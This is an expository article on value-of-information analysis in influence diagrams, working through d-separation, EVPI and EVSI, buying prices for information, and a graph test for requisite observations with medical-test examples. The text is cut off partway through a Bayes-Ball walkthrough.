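# Value of information in decision graphs: telling from the graph when an observation is worth having

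## Decision problems drawn as graphs

In decision analysis, the value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by learning some fact before choosing. For example, a doctor who sees a test result before prescribing will often do better than one who doesn't, and the size of that improvement is the value of the result. Calculating this value normally requires every probability and payoff in the problem. In some problems, though, an influence diagram is enough to show that a particular fact is worthless to the decision-maker, whatever the probabilities and payoffs are. An influence diagram is a graph whose nodes stand for uncertain quantities, choices and payoffs, and whose edges show which of these bear on which others.

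Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced influence diagrams in the late 1970s. Their manuscript circulated as a 1981 technical report but was not published in a journal until decades later (Horvitz, 2005, *From the Guest Editor*). The older tool, the decision tree, has a branch for every possible sequence of choices and events, so it grows exponentially with the number of variables. An influence diagram of the same problem can be much smaller. Luque, Díez and Disdier (2016), in *Optimal sequence of tests for the mediastinal staging of non-small cell lung cancer*, built one with five decisions and 46 independent parameters, for which the equivalent tree has millions of branches.

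### A doctor, a disease, a test and a treatment

A trimmed version of the example with which Luque and colleagues explain the method has four nodes. *Disease* is whether the patient is ill. *Result* is what a test shows. *Treatment* is what the doctor does, and *Health* is how well the patient fares. Four arrows connect them:

- Disease → Result
- Result → Treatment
- Disease → Health
- Treatment → Health

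Disease and Result are chance nodes, which represent uncertain quantities outside the doctor's control and are usually drawn as circles. Treatment is a decision node, drawn as a square. Health is a utility node, drawn as a diamond, and its value is the payoff. The graph must be acyclic, meaning that following the arrows from a node never leads back to it.

An arrow's meaning depends on the node it enters. An arrow into a chance node means that the probabilities there may vary with the variable at the tail, as the chance of a positive result varies with the disease. An arrow into a utility node means that the payoff is a function of the variable at the tail. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means only that the decision-maker knows the variable at the tail when choosing. A decision's observations are the variables with information links into it. The doctor sees the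 result but not the disease itself, so no arrow runs from Disease to Treatment, even though the disease matters to the choice.

In *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, Shachter warns against reading the arrows into a decision as a list of what the decision "depends upon". Choosing a treatment well requires considering how common the disease is and how harsh the drug is, but neither fact needs an arrow into Treatment.

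*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a variable latent at a decision if it has no information link to that decision. Its example is Neptune. Astronomers had inferred the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it stayed latent until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. In the graph, the telescope adds an arrow from the planet to Galle's decision. Working out what an observation is worth always means comparing the graph with the arrow to the graph without it.

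### One graph, many models

The graph so far contains no numbers, and a model adds them. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines a model as a graph, a finite set of possible values for each node, and a probability distribution for each chance and utility node given its parents (the nodes with arrows into it). Decision nodes get no distribution because the decision-maker chooses it. Any such model is compatible with the graph it is built on.

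Whatever fills it is a policy: for each decision, a rule that maps what the decision-maker observes to an action, possibly at random. Once the policy $\pi$ is in place every node has a distribution, and multiplying them gives the probability of each complete outcome $x$:

$$P_\pi(x)=\prod_{C} P(c\mid \mathrm{pa}(C))\;\prod_{D}\pi(d\mid \mathrm{pa}(D))$$

Here $C$ runs over the chance nodes, $D$ over the decisions, and $\mathrm{pa}$ stands for the values of the parents. The expected utility of the policy is the average payoff under these probabilities,

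$$\mathrm{EU}(\pi)=\sum_x P_\pi(x)\,U(x),$$

where $U(x)$ is the sum of all the utility nodes. An optimal policy is one that makes this as large as possible.

Suppose 20% of patients have the disease, and the test is positive for 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. Let Health be 100 for a healthy patient who goes untreated, 80 for a healthy patient who takes the drug, 60 for a sick patient who takes it, and 0 for a sick patient who does not. With two possible test results and two possible actions, the doctor has four deterministic policies.

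| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Treat only if the result is positive | 89.2 |
| Never treat | 80 |
| Always treat | 76 |
| Treat only if the result is negative | 66.8 |

The top figure is the sum of 0.18 × 60 for the sick patients the test catches, 0.02 × 0 for those it misses, 0.08 × 80 for the false alarms and 0.72 × 100 for everyone else. Randomising cannot help, because it only averages the four rows.

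The same graph, with the same four arrows, also allows a model in which the test is worthless because it comes out positive half the time for both sick and healthy patients. Treating on a positive result now yields 78, which is worse than never treating, so the doctor should ignore the test. Since the result is useful in one model and useless in another, a claim based on the graph alone must say either that something holds in every compatible model or that it holds in at least one.

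An arrow therefore allows a dependence but doesn't guarantee it, while a missing arrow rules one out. In an example from Shachter, two coin spins determine a prize, so both have arrows into Prize. If both coins are fair and the player wins when they match, seeing one coin doesn't change the probability of a win, although seeing both shows whether the player has won. This independence can't be read from the arrows, because it depends on the exact probabilities and would disappear if the coins were slightly biased.

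### Reading independence from the arrows

Other independences hold whatever the numbers are, and d-separation is the rule for finding them. The standard reference is *Causal Networks* (Verma and Pearl, 2013), a 1988 paper cited by the year an online archive added it. The rule applies to paths, which are routes through the graph that follow each arrow forwards or backwards. The arrows around each intermediate node on a path form one of three patterns.

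In a chain A → B → C, B passes dependence between A and C until someone observes B. Shachter's example is a stock whose value tomorrow depends on its value today, which depended on its value yesterday. In this graph, yesterday's value helps to predict tomorrow's only for someone who does not know today's.

In a fork, A ← B → C, the middle node is a common cause of the other two. For example, a coin's bias (B) affects both its earlier spins (A) and its next spin (C). Many coins spun on a table do not land heads half the time, so someone who has seen a particular coin land heads nine times in ten should expect heads next. If they already know the coin's exact bias, the earlier spins add no information about the next one. As with the chain, observing the middle node makes the outer two independent.

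The collider, A → B ← C, behaves the opposite way. Observing the common effect B can make its unrelated causes, A and C, dependent. Shachter borrows the story of a visitor who starts sneezing at a friend's house and fears a cold, then notices scratches on the furniture. The friend may have a cat, and the visitor is allergic to cats. Suppose a cold and an allergy attack each have a 10% chance of being present, independently, and the visitor sneezes exactly when at least one is. Before any sneezing, learning about the allergy leaves the chance of a cold at 10%. After a sneeze, the chance of a cold rises to 0.10/0.19, about 53%, because at least one of the two must be present. If the visitor then learns that the allergy is active, the chance of a cold drops back to 10%, because the allergy explains the sneeze.

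Indirect evidence of the effect does the same thing more weakly. Suppose nobody hears the sneeze, but there is a used tissue on the table, which appears 90% of the time after sneezing and 10% otherwise. The tissue alone puts the chance of a cold at about 36%, and learning of the allergy brings it back down to 10%. This is why the rule for colliders has to mention descendants, the nodes reachable from the collider by following arrows forwards.

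The exact definition, in the form van Merwijk and colleagues give it, is as follows. A set of nodes $Z$ blocks a path if at least one of these holds:

- the path contains a chain A → W → B or a fork A ← W → B whose middle node W is in $Z$;
- the path contains a collider A → W ← B such that neither W nor any descendant of W is in $Z$.

A path that $Z$ does not block is active. For disjoint sets $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, the set $Z$ d-separates $X$ from $Y$, written $X \perp Y \mid Z$, if it blocks every path between a node in $X$ and a node in $Y$.

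The sneezing story uses every part of the definition and shows that an observation can create a dependence or remove one. One path connects the scratches to the cold: Scratches ← Cat → Allergy → Sneezing ← Cold. When nothing is observed, the collider at Sneezing blocks the path, so scratched furniture is no evidence about colds. Once the visitor sneezes, the path is active and the scratches make a cold less likely. If the visitor then also sees the cat, the fork at Cat blocks the path and the scratches no longer affect the probability of a cold.

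D-separation applies to decision nodes too, because under a fixed policy an action is a random variable. In the doctor's graph, Result d-separates Disease from Treatment because it blocks the chain through Result, and the only other path is blocked at Health, an unobserved collider. Under any policy, then, patients with the same result are equally likely to get the drug whether or not they have the disease.

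Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, another early paper with a late online date, state that the rule is sound and complete. Soundness means that if $Z$ d-separates $X$ from $Y$, then $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$ in every probability distribution that fits the graph. Completeness means that if $Z$ does not d-separate them, at least one fitting distribution makes them dependent given $Z$, so no other test based only on the arrows could find an independence that the rule misses. Their algorithm finds every node that a given set d-separates from a given node, in time proportional to the number of arrows.

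All of this assumes that the graph is correct, and people do draw wrong ones. For years the accepted model of bidding for contracts assumed that, once a company knows its own bid, its rivals' bids provide no further information about the contract's value. Shachter recounts how the mistake was discovered in 1971, after it had led oil companies to overpay by many millions of dollars for leases on the Gulf Coast. The corrected graph is a fork, with an arrow from the contract's value to each bid. Winning then implies that the rivals valued the contract less, which gives the winner a reason to doubt its own estimate.

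### What the decision-maker remembers

When a problem has several decisions, we need to ask whether the decision maker still knows at a later decision what happened at an earlier one. This question did not arise in the doctor's four-node example, but it does in the full example of Luque and colleagues, where the doctor first decides whether to order the test and later decides on the treatment.

Decision graphs traditionally assume no-forgetting, or perfect recall, which means that at every decision the decision-maker knows all earlier decisions and everything observed before them. Shachter, like many who assume it, leaves the implied arrows out of the drawing to reduce clutter. A missing arrow into a decision is then ambiguous, because the decision-maker may know the variable anyway.

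Perfect recall is often unrealistic. *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, a paper from 2000 (Nilsson and Lauritzen, 2013), describes a pig breeder who raises pigs for four months and then sells them. Each month a vet runs an unreliable test for a disease and decides whether to treat the pig. A pig that is healthy at the end sells for more. The breeder keeps no records on individual pigs, so each treatment decision depends only on that month's result. The graph therefore has three information links, one into each of the three treatment decisions. With full records it would need nine: one into the first decision, three into the second and five into the third. The rule for the third decision would then have to cover 32 cases instead of two.

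Nilsson and Lauritzen's limited-memory influence diagram can represent both breeders because it makes memory explicit. When making a decision, the decision-maker knows exactly the variables with arrows into it, so anything remembered from earlier needs its own arrow. A no-forgetting diagram can be converted without losing anything by adding arrows into each decision from every earlier decision and from the observations available at those earlier decisions. Limited-memory diagrams can also represent agents who forget and teams whose members don't share information.

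The meaning of "influence diagram" has changed over time. According to *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (2011), Howard and Matheson defined the term generally and used a separate name, decision networks, for the case with ordered decisions and no forgetting. Later writers often made no forgetting part of the definition of an influence diagram. Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams*, use the term for both cases again. Van Merwijk and colleagues draw every remembered item as a link, though their main theorem requires only that the graph be soluble. Solubility is a weaker condition than no forgetting, and it means that each decision can be optimised without knowing the rules used at earlier ones.

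### When the arrows have to be causal

For valuing information, the arrow between Disease and Result can point either way. Disease → Result is the natural choice, since diseases cause test results, but one could draw Result → Disease instead, give the result a 26% chance of being positive, and make the disease 69% likely after a positive result and just under 3% likely after a negative one. Those figures follow from the earlier ones by Bayes' rule, so every complete outcome keeps its probability under every policy, and the table of expected utilities does not change. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) note in *Agent Incentives* that their results on the value of information do not require causal diagrams. The model must still be right about what would happen under each available action, and Shachter calls that part causal even in an ordinary influence diagram.

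Two graphs that encode the same independences can imply different effects of intervening on a chance node. Shachter compares two graphs of a vehicle with a fuel tank, a gauge and a mission that needs a full tank. The first has arrows from Tank to Gauge and from Tank to Mission, and the second runs Gauge → Tank → Mission. D-separation finds the same independences in both, so passive observation cannot distinguish them. Intervening on the gauge means cutting any arrows into it and making it a decision. In the first graph, setting the gauge then changes nothing else. The second graph absurdly implies that setting the gauge to "full" fills the tank and helps the mission.

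Friedl and colleagues need causal arrows for the same reason. They treat a change in the environment as an intervention that gives some variables a new distribution and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. When the wind gauge at a weather station jams, the reading changes but the wind does not, and only a graph with causal arrows represents this correctly. Influence diagrams whose arrows follow the causal structure of the environment are called causal influence diagrams. Counterfactual questions, such as whether this patient would have recovered without the drug, require more than causal arrows. For these, *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* uses diagrams in canonical form, where every uncertain quantity that a decision affects is a deterministic function of its parents, and the remaining randomness is in separate nodes that the decision does not affect.

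## The value of perfect and imperfect information

The value of information is the best expected utility attainable with the information link minus the best attainable without it. For a variable $Y$ that someone might observe before a decision $D$,

$$\mathrm{VoI}(Y)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{Y\to D}}\mathrm{EU}(\pi)\;-\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{EU}(\pi),$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies available without the link $Y\to D$, and $\Pi_{Y\to D}$ is the set available with it. The probabilities, the payoffs and the other arrows stay the same. If $Y$ is already in the model, solving it again with the link needs no new numbers. Shachter (2013), in *Efficient Value of Information Computation*, describes solving a finished model many times in this way, changing what the decision-maker knows about one variable at a time.

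This example uses the doctor's four-node graph again, with simpler numbers. The patient has the disease with probability 0.3. Treatment gives a utility of 80 in every case, because the drug cures the disease but has side effects. Without treatment, a healthy patient gets 100 and a sick one gets 0. A doctor who knows nothing more can expect a utility of 80 from treating and 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70 from not treating, so the best policy is to treat everyone.

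### Knowing the disease for certain

If we now add an arrow from Disease to Treatment, the doctor knows who is sick. The sick get the drug and have a utility of 80, while the healthy go without it and have a utility of 100. The expected utility is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 100 = 94, so knowing the disease is worth 94 − 80 = 14.

This is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI. If $u(a,x)$ is the utility of action $a$ when the true state is $x$, then

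$$\mathrm{EVPI}=\sum_x P(x)\,\max_a u(a,x)\;-\;\max_a\sum_x P(x)\,u(a,x).$$

The two terms differ only in the order of choosing and averaging. An informed doctor picks the best action in each state and then averages over the states, whereas an uninformed doctor has to average first and then pick a single action for all of them.

Counting mistakes also gives 14. Treating everyone is wrong only for the healthy, who make up 70% of patients and lose 20 each, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 20 = 14. *Value of Information* (2017), on research design in statistics, similarly defines the EVPI as the expected loss from the present choice minus the expected loss from the choice one would make knowing the truth.

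Writers differ on what "perfect information" includes. In health economics, EVPI usually means the value of learning every uncertain quantity in the model at once, and the value of learning just one of them is called the expected value of partial perfect information. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (Poh and Horvitz, 2013) uses EVPI for the value of learning a single chance node. In the doctor's problem the two meanings coincide, because the disease is the only uncertain quantity that affects the payoff.

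The doctor cannot observe Health before choosing the treatment, because the treatment affects it, and an arrow from Health back to Treatment would create a cycle. Poh and Horvitz therefore leave EVPI undefined for any node downstream of the decision until someone redraws the diagram in canonical form. The redrawn diagram has a new node for how the patient would fare under each possible treatment. The decision does not affect that node, so the value of knowing it in advance is defined.

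### Tests that make mistakes

Real tests are imperfect. A test's sensitivity is the share of sick patients who test positive, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients who test negative. Suppose the doctor can use a good test, with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8, or a weak one, with sensitivity 0.6 and specificity 0.5.

With the good test, 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 of all patients are sick and test positive, and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 are healthy and test positive. The probability of a positive result is therefore 0.41, and the chance of disease given that result is 0.27/0.41, or about 66%. The same method gives the other figures.

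| Test and result | Probability of result | Chance of disease | Utility if treated | Expected utility if not treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, positive | 0.41 | 65.9% | 80 | 34.1 |
| Good, negative | 0.59 | 5.1% | 80 | 94.9 |
| Weak, positive | 0.53 | 34.0% | 80 | 66.0 |
| Weak, negative | 0.47 | 25.5% | 80 | 74.5 |

With the good test, the doctor should treat after a positive result and not after a negative one. The expected utility is 0.41 × 80 + 0.59 × 94.9 = 88.8, so the test is worth 8.8. This is the expected value of sample information, or EVSI. For a result $Y$ with possible values $y$,

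$$\mathrm{EVSI}(Y)=\sum_y P(y)\,\max_a\sum_x P(x\mid y)\,u(a,x)\;-\;\max_a\sum_x P(x)\,u(a,x).$$

The word "sample" comes from statistics, where the observation is typically a data set that someone might collect. In the graph, the EVSI is the value of the link from Result to Treatment, just as the EVPI is the value of the link from Disease to Treatment. If the test never errs, $y$ reveals $x$ and the EVSI equals the EVPI.

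The weak test is worth nothing, even though its results are correlated with the disease. A negative result should lower the doctor's estimate of the chance of disease from 30% to 25.5%. But if the chance of disease is $p$, not treating has an expected utility of $100(1-p)$, which exceeds 80 only when $p$ is below 20%. Neither result brings the chance that low, so the doctor treats everyone whatever the result, for an expected utility of 0.53 × 80 + 0.47 × 80 = 80.

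How good does a test have to be? Compared with treating everyone, withholding the drug after a negative result gains 20 for each healthy patient and loses 80 for each sick one. With sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, and provided a positive result is at least as likely for the sick as for the healthy, the value of the test is

$$\max\{0,\;0.7c\times 20-0.3(1-s)\times 80\}=\max\{0,\;14c-24(1-s)\}.$$

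For the good test this is 11.2 − 2.4 = 8.8. For the weak test the second expression is 7 − 9.6 = −2.6. The doctor would lose 2.6 by acting on the results, so the test's value is 0. Raising its specificity from 0.5 to 0.7 would make it worth 0.2.

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* states that information has value only if it changes the decision. In its example, a government will adopt a health policy if it expects the policy to prevent more than 500 strokes. Further research on the number of strokes prevented has value only if it might move the estimate across 500.

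### Free information cannot lower expected utility

None of these values is negative, and for an expected-utility maximiser that holds generally. Let $a^*$ be the best action without the observation. After any result $y$ the decision-maker can still choose $a^*$, so the best action given $y$ does at least as well:

$$\max_a\sum_x P(x\mid y)\,u(a,x)\;\ge\;\sum_x P(x\mid y)\,u(a^*,x).$$

Multiplying both sides by $P(y)$ and adding over all the results turns the left side into the expected utility of observing first and then choosing. On the right, the conditional probabilities average back to $P(x)$, which leaves the expected utility of $a^*$, the best available without the observation. The mean of the maxima is therefore at least the maximum of the means. Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy in *Don’t Look Now*. A government that wants the highest total income does at least as well by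 choosing the best tax regime for each state separately as by imposing one regime on the whole country, because it could choose that same regime for every state.

The gain is strictly positive exactly when no single action is best after every result that can occur. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, instead says there is a gain unless the set of best actions is the same after every result. This condition can wrongly imply a gain when actions tie. For example, after a negative result on a test with sensitivity 0.65 and specificity 0.6, the chance of disease is exactly 20%, and treating and not treating are equally good. After a positive result, only treating is best. The sets of best actions differ, but treating is in both, so the test is worth 14 × 0.6 − 24 × 0.35 = 0.

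Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* uses a graph for the general case that also makes the doctor's numbers easier to see. For the doctor, it plots the best attainable expected utility against the chance of disease. The curve falls from 100 at 0% to 80 at 20%, then stays flat because the doctor treats. A test splits the starting chance of 30% into two new chances, one for each result. A straight line joins the points on the curve at those two chances, and its height at 30% is the expected utility with the test. For the good test, the line runs from 94.9 down to 80 and passes 8.8 above the curve at 30%. Both ends of the weak test's line lie on the flat part, so the line and the curve coincide. No such line can pass below the curve, because the curve is convex.

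The flat part exists because the doctor has only two options. In an unpublished note from the 1920s that Skyrms describes, Frank Ramsey considered a person who can adjust an action continuously, and made assumptions under which the curve bends everywhere. Any observation that changes the probability then has positive value. If the doctor could adjust the dose, and the best dose changed whenever the chance of disease did, even the weak test would be worth something.

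The result holds in expectation, but an individual patient can still be worse off. Of all patients, 3% are sick but test negative on the good test. They don't get the drug and end up at 0. If the doctor had ignored the test, they would have got the drug and ended up at 80.

The proof also makes several assumptions, and knowing more can do harm where they fail. "Free" has to exclude every cost, including time and missed opportunities. The decision-maker must expect to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Looking must not change the thing observed or the actions available. Skyrms illustrates this last assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check.

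I. J. Good published the best-known version of the proof in 1967. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on more evidence. If probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, then the chance that a horse will win given only its jockey is just as correct as the chance given everything known about the race. Good answered that acting on the fuller evidence has at least as high an expected utility. Ramsey had already reached a similar result in his note, though Skyrms only found it in the Cambridge archives in 1986. Torsell adds a neglected predecessor, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who showed in 1931 that the expected gains from a series of bets are at least as large for a better-informed bettor. Leonard Savage published another proof in 1954.

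### Utility and price

Two ways to measure this gain in practice emerged around that time. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* recounts that Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 book, *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, measured the value of information by the increase in expected utility, while Ronald Howard's papers measured it by a buying price, the most the decision-maker should pay for the information. Poh and Horvitz take their definition of EVPI from Howard's 1966 and 1967 papers, so their EVPI is also a price.

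To compare the two measures, let the patient be a racehorse that its owner is about to sell, and let the payoffs of 80, 100 and 0 be thousands of dollars. Write $v(a,x)$ for the money and $U$ for the owner's utility of money. The buying price of perfect information is the number $b$ that satisfies

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\max_a U\big(v(a,x)-b\big)\;=\;\max_a\sum_x P(x)\,U\big(v(a,x)\big).$$

On the left, the owner pays $b$ and learns whether the horse is sick, and on the right, they pay nothing and learn nothing. The buying price is the value of $b$ at which the owner is indifferent between the two. If the owner is risk-neutral, meaning that $U$ is linear, $b$ can be taken out of the sum, so the buying price equals the difference in expected payoffs, $14,000.

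For a risk-averse owner, the difference in expected utility is in units of utility, not dollars. One way to convert it to dollars is to use certainty equivalents. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure sum that the owner likes as much as the gamble. The table compares the measures of the value of perfect information for three owners, where $x$ is the payoff in thousands of dollars and each owner has no other money.

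| Utility of money | Rise in expected utility | Rise in certainty equivalent | Buying price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 14 | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| $1-e^{-x/100}$ | 0.057 | $13,570 | $13,570 |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 0.739 | $13,770 | $13,720 |

The last two columns agree for linear and exponential utility because these have what Howard called the delta property, which means that adding the same sum to every outcome of a gamble raises its certainty equivalent by that sum. Paying for information subtracts the same sum from every outcome, so an analyst can find the value of information by subtracting the certainty equivalent without the information from the certainty equivalent with it for free. For other utility functions, paying the fee changes the owner's attitude to the remaining gambles, and the analyst has to solve for $b$ by trial and error. Shachter therefore notes that the difference in dollar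 values only approximates the value of information. In the square-root case the error is just $50.

The selling price of information is the least the owner would accept to give up information already promised. For the owner with square-root utility, it is $13,770, a little above the buying price. *Ordinal Equivalence of Buying and Selling Prices for Information* proves that if the two prices rank sources of information identically in all decision problems that share a utility function, that function must be linear or exponential.

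Risk aversion can raise or lower the price a decision maker would pay for information. The exponential owner in the table would pay about $6,700 for the good test, against $8,800 for a risk-neutral one, because using the test means accepting a 3% chance of being left with a sick and worthless horse. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives an example that shows both effects. One department of a company can either do nothing or take an even gamble between gaining and losing $1,000. Another can take either a sure $1,000 or a gamble with a 90% chance of gaining $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. A risk-neutral company would pay $500 to know the first gamble's outcome in advance and $300 to know the second's. If both departments instead have the exponential utility $1-e^{-x/3000}$, with $x$ in dollars, the first price falls to about $460 and the second rises to about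 $620. The second price rises because the information lets the company avoid a loss that it would otherwise have risked.

The two measures also rank these sources differently. Advance knowledge raises expected utility by 0.142 in the first department and by 0.123 in the second, although it is worth more money there. The paper proves that only linear utility rules out such reversals between problems, and it recommends that departments report prices or certainty equivalents to headquarters.

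None of this affects whether an observation has any value. As long as the decision-maker prefers more money to less, the buying price is positive exactly when the observation raises expected utility, because only then is there a fee small enough to be worth paying. A test that separates worthless observations from possibly useful ones can therefore use the simpler measure, the difference in expected utility.

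### Paying for a test

When a test has a cost in the same units as the payoff, and utility is linear in those units, the test's net value is the value of its information minus the cost. If the good test takes 3 points off a patient's utility through pain and delay, its net value is 8.8 − 3 = 5.8. An infallible test that takes off 10 has a net value of only 14 − 10 = 4, so the doctor should prefer the less accurate one. No test of the disease can be worth more than perfect information, which is worth 14 here, so the doctor can reject any test that takes off more than 14, however accurate it is. *Value of Information* calls this net value the expected net benefit of sampling, and researchers planning a study typically look for the sample size that maximizes it.

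So far the graph has either included the test or left it out. To model the choice of whether to run the test, the analyst adds an earlier decision node, Order, with arrows to Result, Treatment and a utility node for the test's cost. Result now has three possible values, and its probabilities depend on both Order and Disease.

| Order | Patient | Positive | Negative | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
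| Test | Sick | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Test | Healthy | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| No test | Either | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The doctor solves this by working backwards. Without a test result, the best treatment decision yields 80. With the test, the best rule yields 88.8, or 85.8 after subtracting the cost of 3, so the doctor should order the test. At the same cost, the weak test would yield 80 − 3 = 77, so the doctor should not order it.

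In this larger diagram, the link from Result to Treatment is worth 5.8, with the cost of the test already subtracted. With the link, the best policy yields 85.8. Without it, a test would add cost without informing the treatment, so the doctor would order none and get 80.

The standard example of this construction is the oil wildcatter, a speculative driller whom Raiffa introduced in 1968. *Information/Relevance Influence Diagrams* (2013) gives a version in which the wildcatter first chooses between two seismic tests and no test, and then decides whether to drill, knowing both the earlier choice and the result. The possible results are an open structure (suggesting a dry well), a closed structure (suggesting oil) and "no result". Terho and colleagues extend the problem to a series of optional tests before the drilling decision.

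The "no result" value is convenient, but it adds impossible combinations to the model. The doctor's treatment rule formally has to cover six combinations of Order and Result, of which only three are possible. In *Solving Asymmetric Decision Problems with Influence Diagrams* (2013), a used-car buyer has four options for a first test, including none, and the first result has four possible values, including "no result". Only eight of the sixteen combinations can occur. The buyer also chooses a second test, and some options for it are available only after a particular first test. A conventional algorithm works out the best second test for every combination, including the impossible ones.

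## Testing an observation from the graph when there is one decision

When a problem has one decision, a test with four steps shows whether the graph alone rules out an observation as worthless. To test a variable $X$ for a decision $D$:

1. Check that $X$ is not a descendant of $D$. If it is, the decision-maker cannot know it in time.
2. If there is no information link from $X$ to $D$, add one.
3. Find the utility nodes that are descendants of $D$. Call them $U_D$ and ignore the others.
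4. Let $O$ be the other observations of $D$, and check whether $D$ and $O$ together d-separate $X$ from $U_D$:

$$X\perp U_D\mid \{D\}\cup O.$$

If they do, $X$ is nonrequisite, and its value of information is zero in every model with that graph. Otherwise $X$ is requisite. The definition comes from *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Lauritzen and Nilsson, 2001), which applies it to existing observations. Step 2 extends it to variables the decision-maker does not yet observe.

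Step 3 leaves out payoffs that the decision cannot change. Suppose the patient also loses wages when ill, whatever the treatment. The patient's rate of pay helps predict total utility, but it gives the doctor no reason to prefer one treatment to another.

Step 4 conditions on $D$ to block the path $X\to D\to U_D$. Otherwise this path would be active for every observation, and every observation would count as requisite. The conditioning set must also leave out $X$, because conditioning on $X$ would block every path that starts from it. Everitt and colleagues find this mistake in *Welldefined Decision Scenarios* (Nielsen and Jensen 2013, a 1999 paper with a later online date). Taken literally, its criterion conditions on all the observations, including the one being tested, so it misses useful observations.

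A requisite observation may still be worthless in a particular model, as the result of the doctor's weak test was.

### Why a nonrequisite observation is worth nothing

Suppose $X$ is nonrequisite and the decision-maker can see it. Let $V$ be the sum of the utilities in $U_D$. After seeing $X=x$ and $O=o$, the decision-maker wants the action $d$ with the highest expected $V$, because no action changes the other utilities. D-separation is sound, so in every model with this graph $V$ is independent of $X$ given $D$ and $O$. Therefore

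$$\mathrm{E}[V\mid d,o,x]=\mathrm{E}[V\mid d,o].$$

The right-hand side does not contain $x$, so an action that is best for one value of $x$ is best for all of them. If several actions tie, the decision-maker can pick the same one for every value of $x$. This gives an optimal rule that uses only $o$. The decision-maker can still follow this rule without the link from $X$, and its expected utility is the same. Removing the link therefore does not lower the maximum expected utility, so the value of information is zero.

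The two expectations are conditional on the action $d$, so they are undefined if the policy never takes $d$. Lauritzen and Nilsson avoid this by calculating them under a policy that picks every action with equal probability, whatever it observes. This doesn't affect the comparison, because once the observations are fixed, an action has the same consequences whichever policy selected it.

### A lab report and a miscalibrated machine

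We can illustrate the test by adding two variables to the doctor's graph. *Report* is a typed copy of the result, and *Calibration* is the state of the machine that produced it. The new arrows are Result → Report and Calibration → Result. The doctor sees the result on the machine's screen.

A doctor who has seen the result gains nothing by also reading the report. Every path from Report to Health runs through Result, except the one along the information link that reading the report would add. Result blocks the path Report ← Result ← Disease → Health because the doctor has already observed it, and Treatment blocks the path along the added link. The report is therefore nonrequisite. In the model with the good test, the chance of disease after a positive result is 65.9% whether or not the typist copied the result correctly.

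*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example. A system uses the step count from a fitness tracker to recommend how many calories a person should eat. An estimate of walking distance calculated only from the step count is informative about the person's activity, but it adds nothing to what the step count already provides.

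A doctor who knew only the machine's calibration would learn nothing about the patient. But Result is a common effect of Calibration and Disease, so once the doctor observes Result, the path Calibration → Result ← Disease → Health becomes active. Calibration is therefore requisite.

Suppose that four machines in five are well calibrated. They detect every sick patient and give a negative result for 87.5% of healthy ones. The fifth machine is broken and gives a positive result half the time, whether or not the patient is sick. Averaged over all the machines, the sensitivity is 0.9 and the specificity 0.8, the same as for the good test before, so the result alone is still worth 8.8. A doctor who knows the machine's state will ignore a negative result from a broken one and treat the patient. These make up 10% of all results, and for these patients treatment yields 80 on average and no treatment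 yields 70. Knowing the calibration therefore adds 0.1 × 10 = 1.

If the doctor cannot see the screen, the answers change. Suppose the typist gets 5% of results wrong. The report then works as a test with sensitivity 0.86 and specificity 0.77, and its value, by the formula for the value of a test, is 14 × 0.77 − 24 × 0.14 = 7.4.

| What the doctor already observes | Value of adding Report | Value of adding Calibration |
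|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 | 0 |
| Result | 0 | 1 |

Seeing the result makes the report worthless and the calibration useful. Whether an observation is requisite therefore depends on the other observations, and the analyst has to repeat the graph test when those change. For instance, if the doctor could observe the disease directly, Disease would block every path from the other three variables to Health, and all three would be nonrequisite.

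Shachter describes the same pattern with an HIV test. The type of test someone takes is unrelated to whether they are infected, but it becomes relevant once they see the result.

### The Bayes-Ball algorithm

Tracing every path by hand is impractical in a large graph. *Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 1998) replaces this with an imaginary ball that moves along the arrows, starting from the utilities that the decision can affect. At each node, the ball's next moves depend on whether the node is observed and which way the ball came in. The decision under study counts as observed.

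| Node | Ball arrives from a child | Ball arrives from a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Unobserved | Goes to all parents and all children | Goes to all children |
| Observed | Stops | Goes back to all parents |

A node's children are the nodes its outgoing arrows point to. When the ball has several possible moves, it makes all of them. The rules reproduce the three patterns of d-separation. The ball passes through the middle node of a chain or a fork if that node is unobserved, and it passes from one parent of a collider to another if the collider is observed.

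An extra rule applies to unobserved nodes whose values are exact functions of their parents. A ball that arrives at such a node from a child goes only to the parents, because the parents' values determine the node's value. If a parent is uncertain, the ball will come back down from that parent.

Here is a run on the doctor's graph, with Result as the only observation. The algorithm ignores information links.

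1. The ball starts at Health, as if it had come from a child, and goes to the parents, Treatment and Disease.
2. At Treatment, which counts as observed, it stops.
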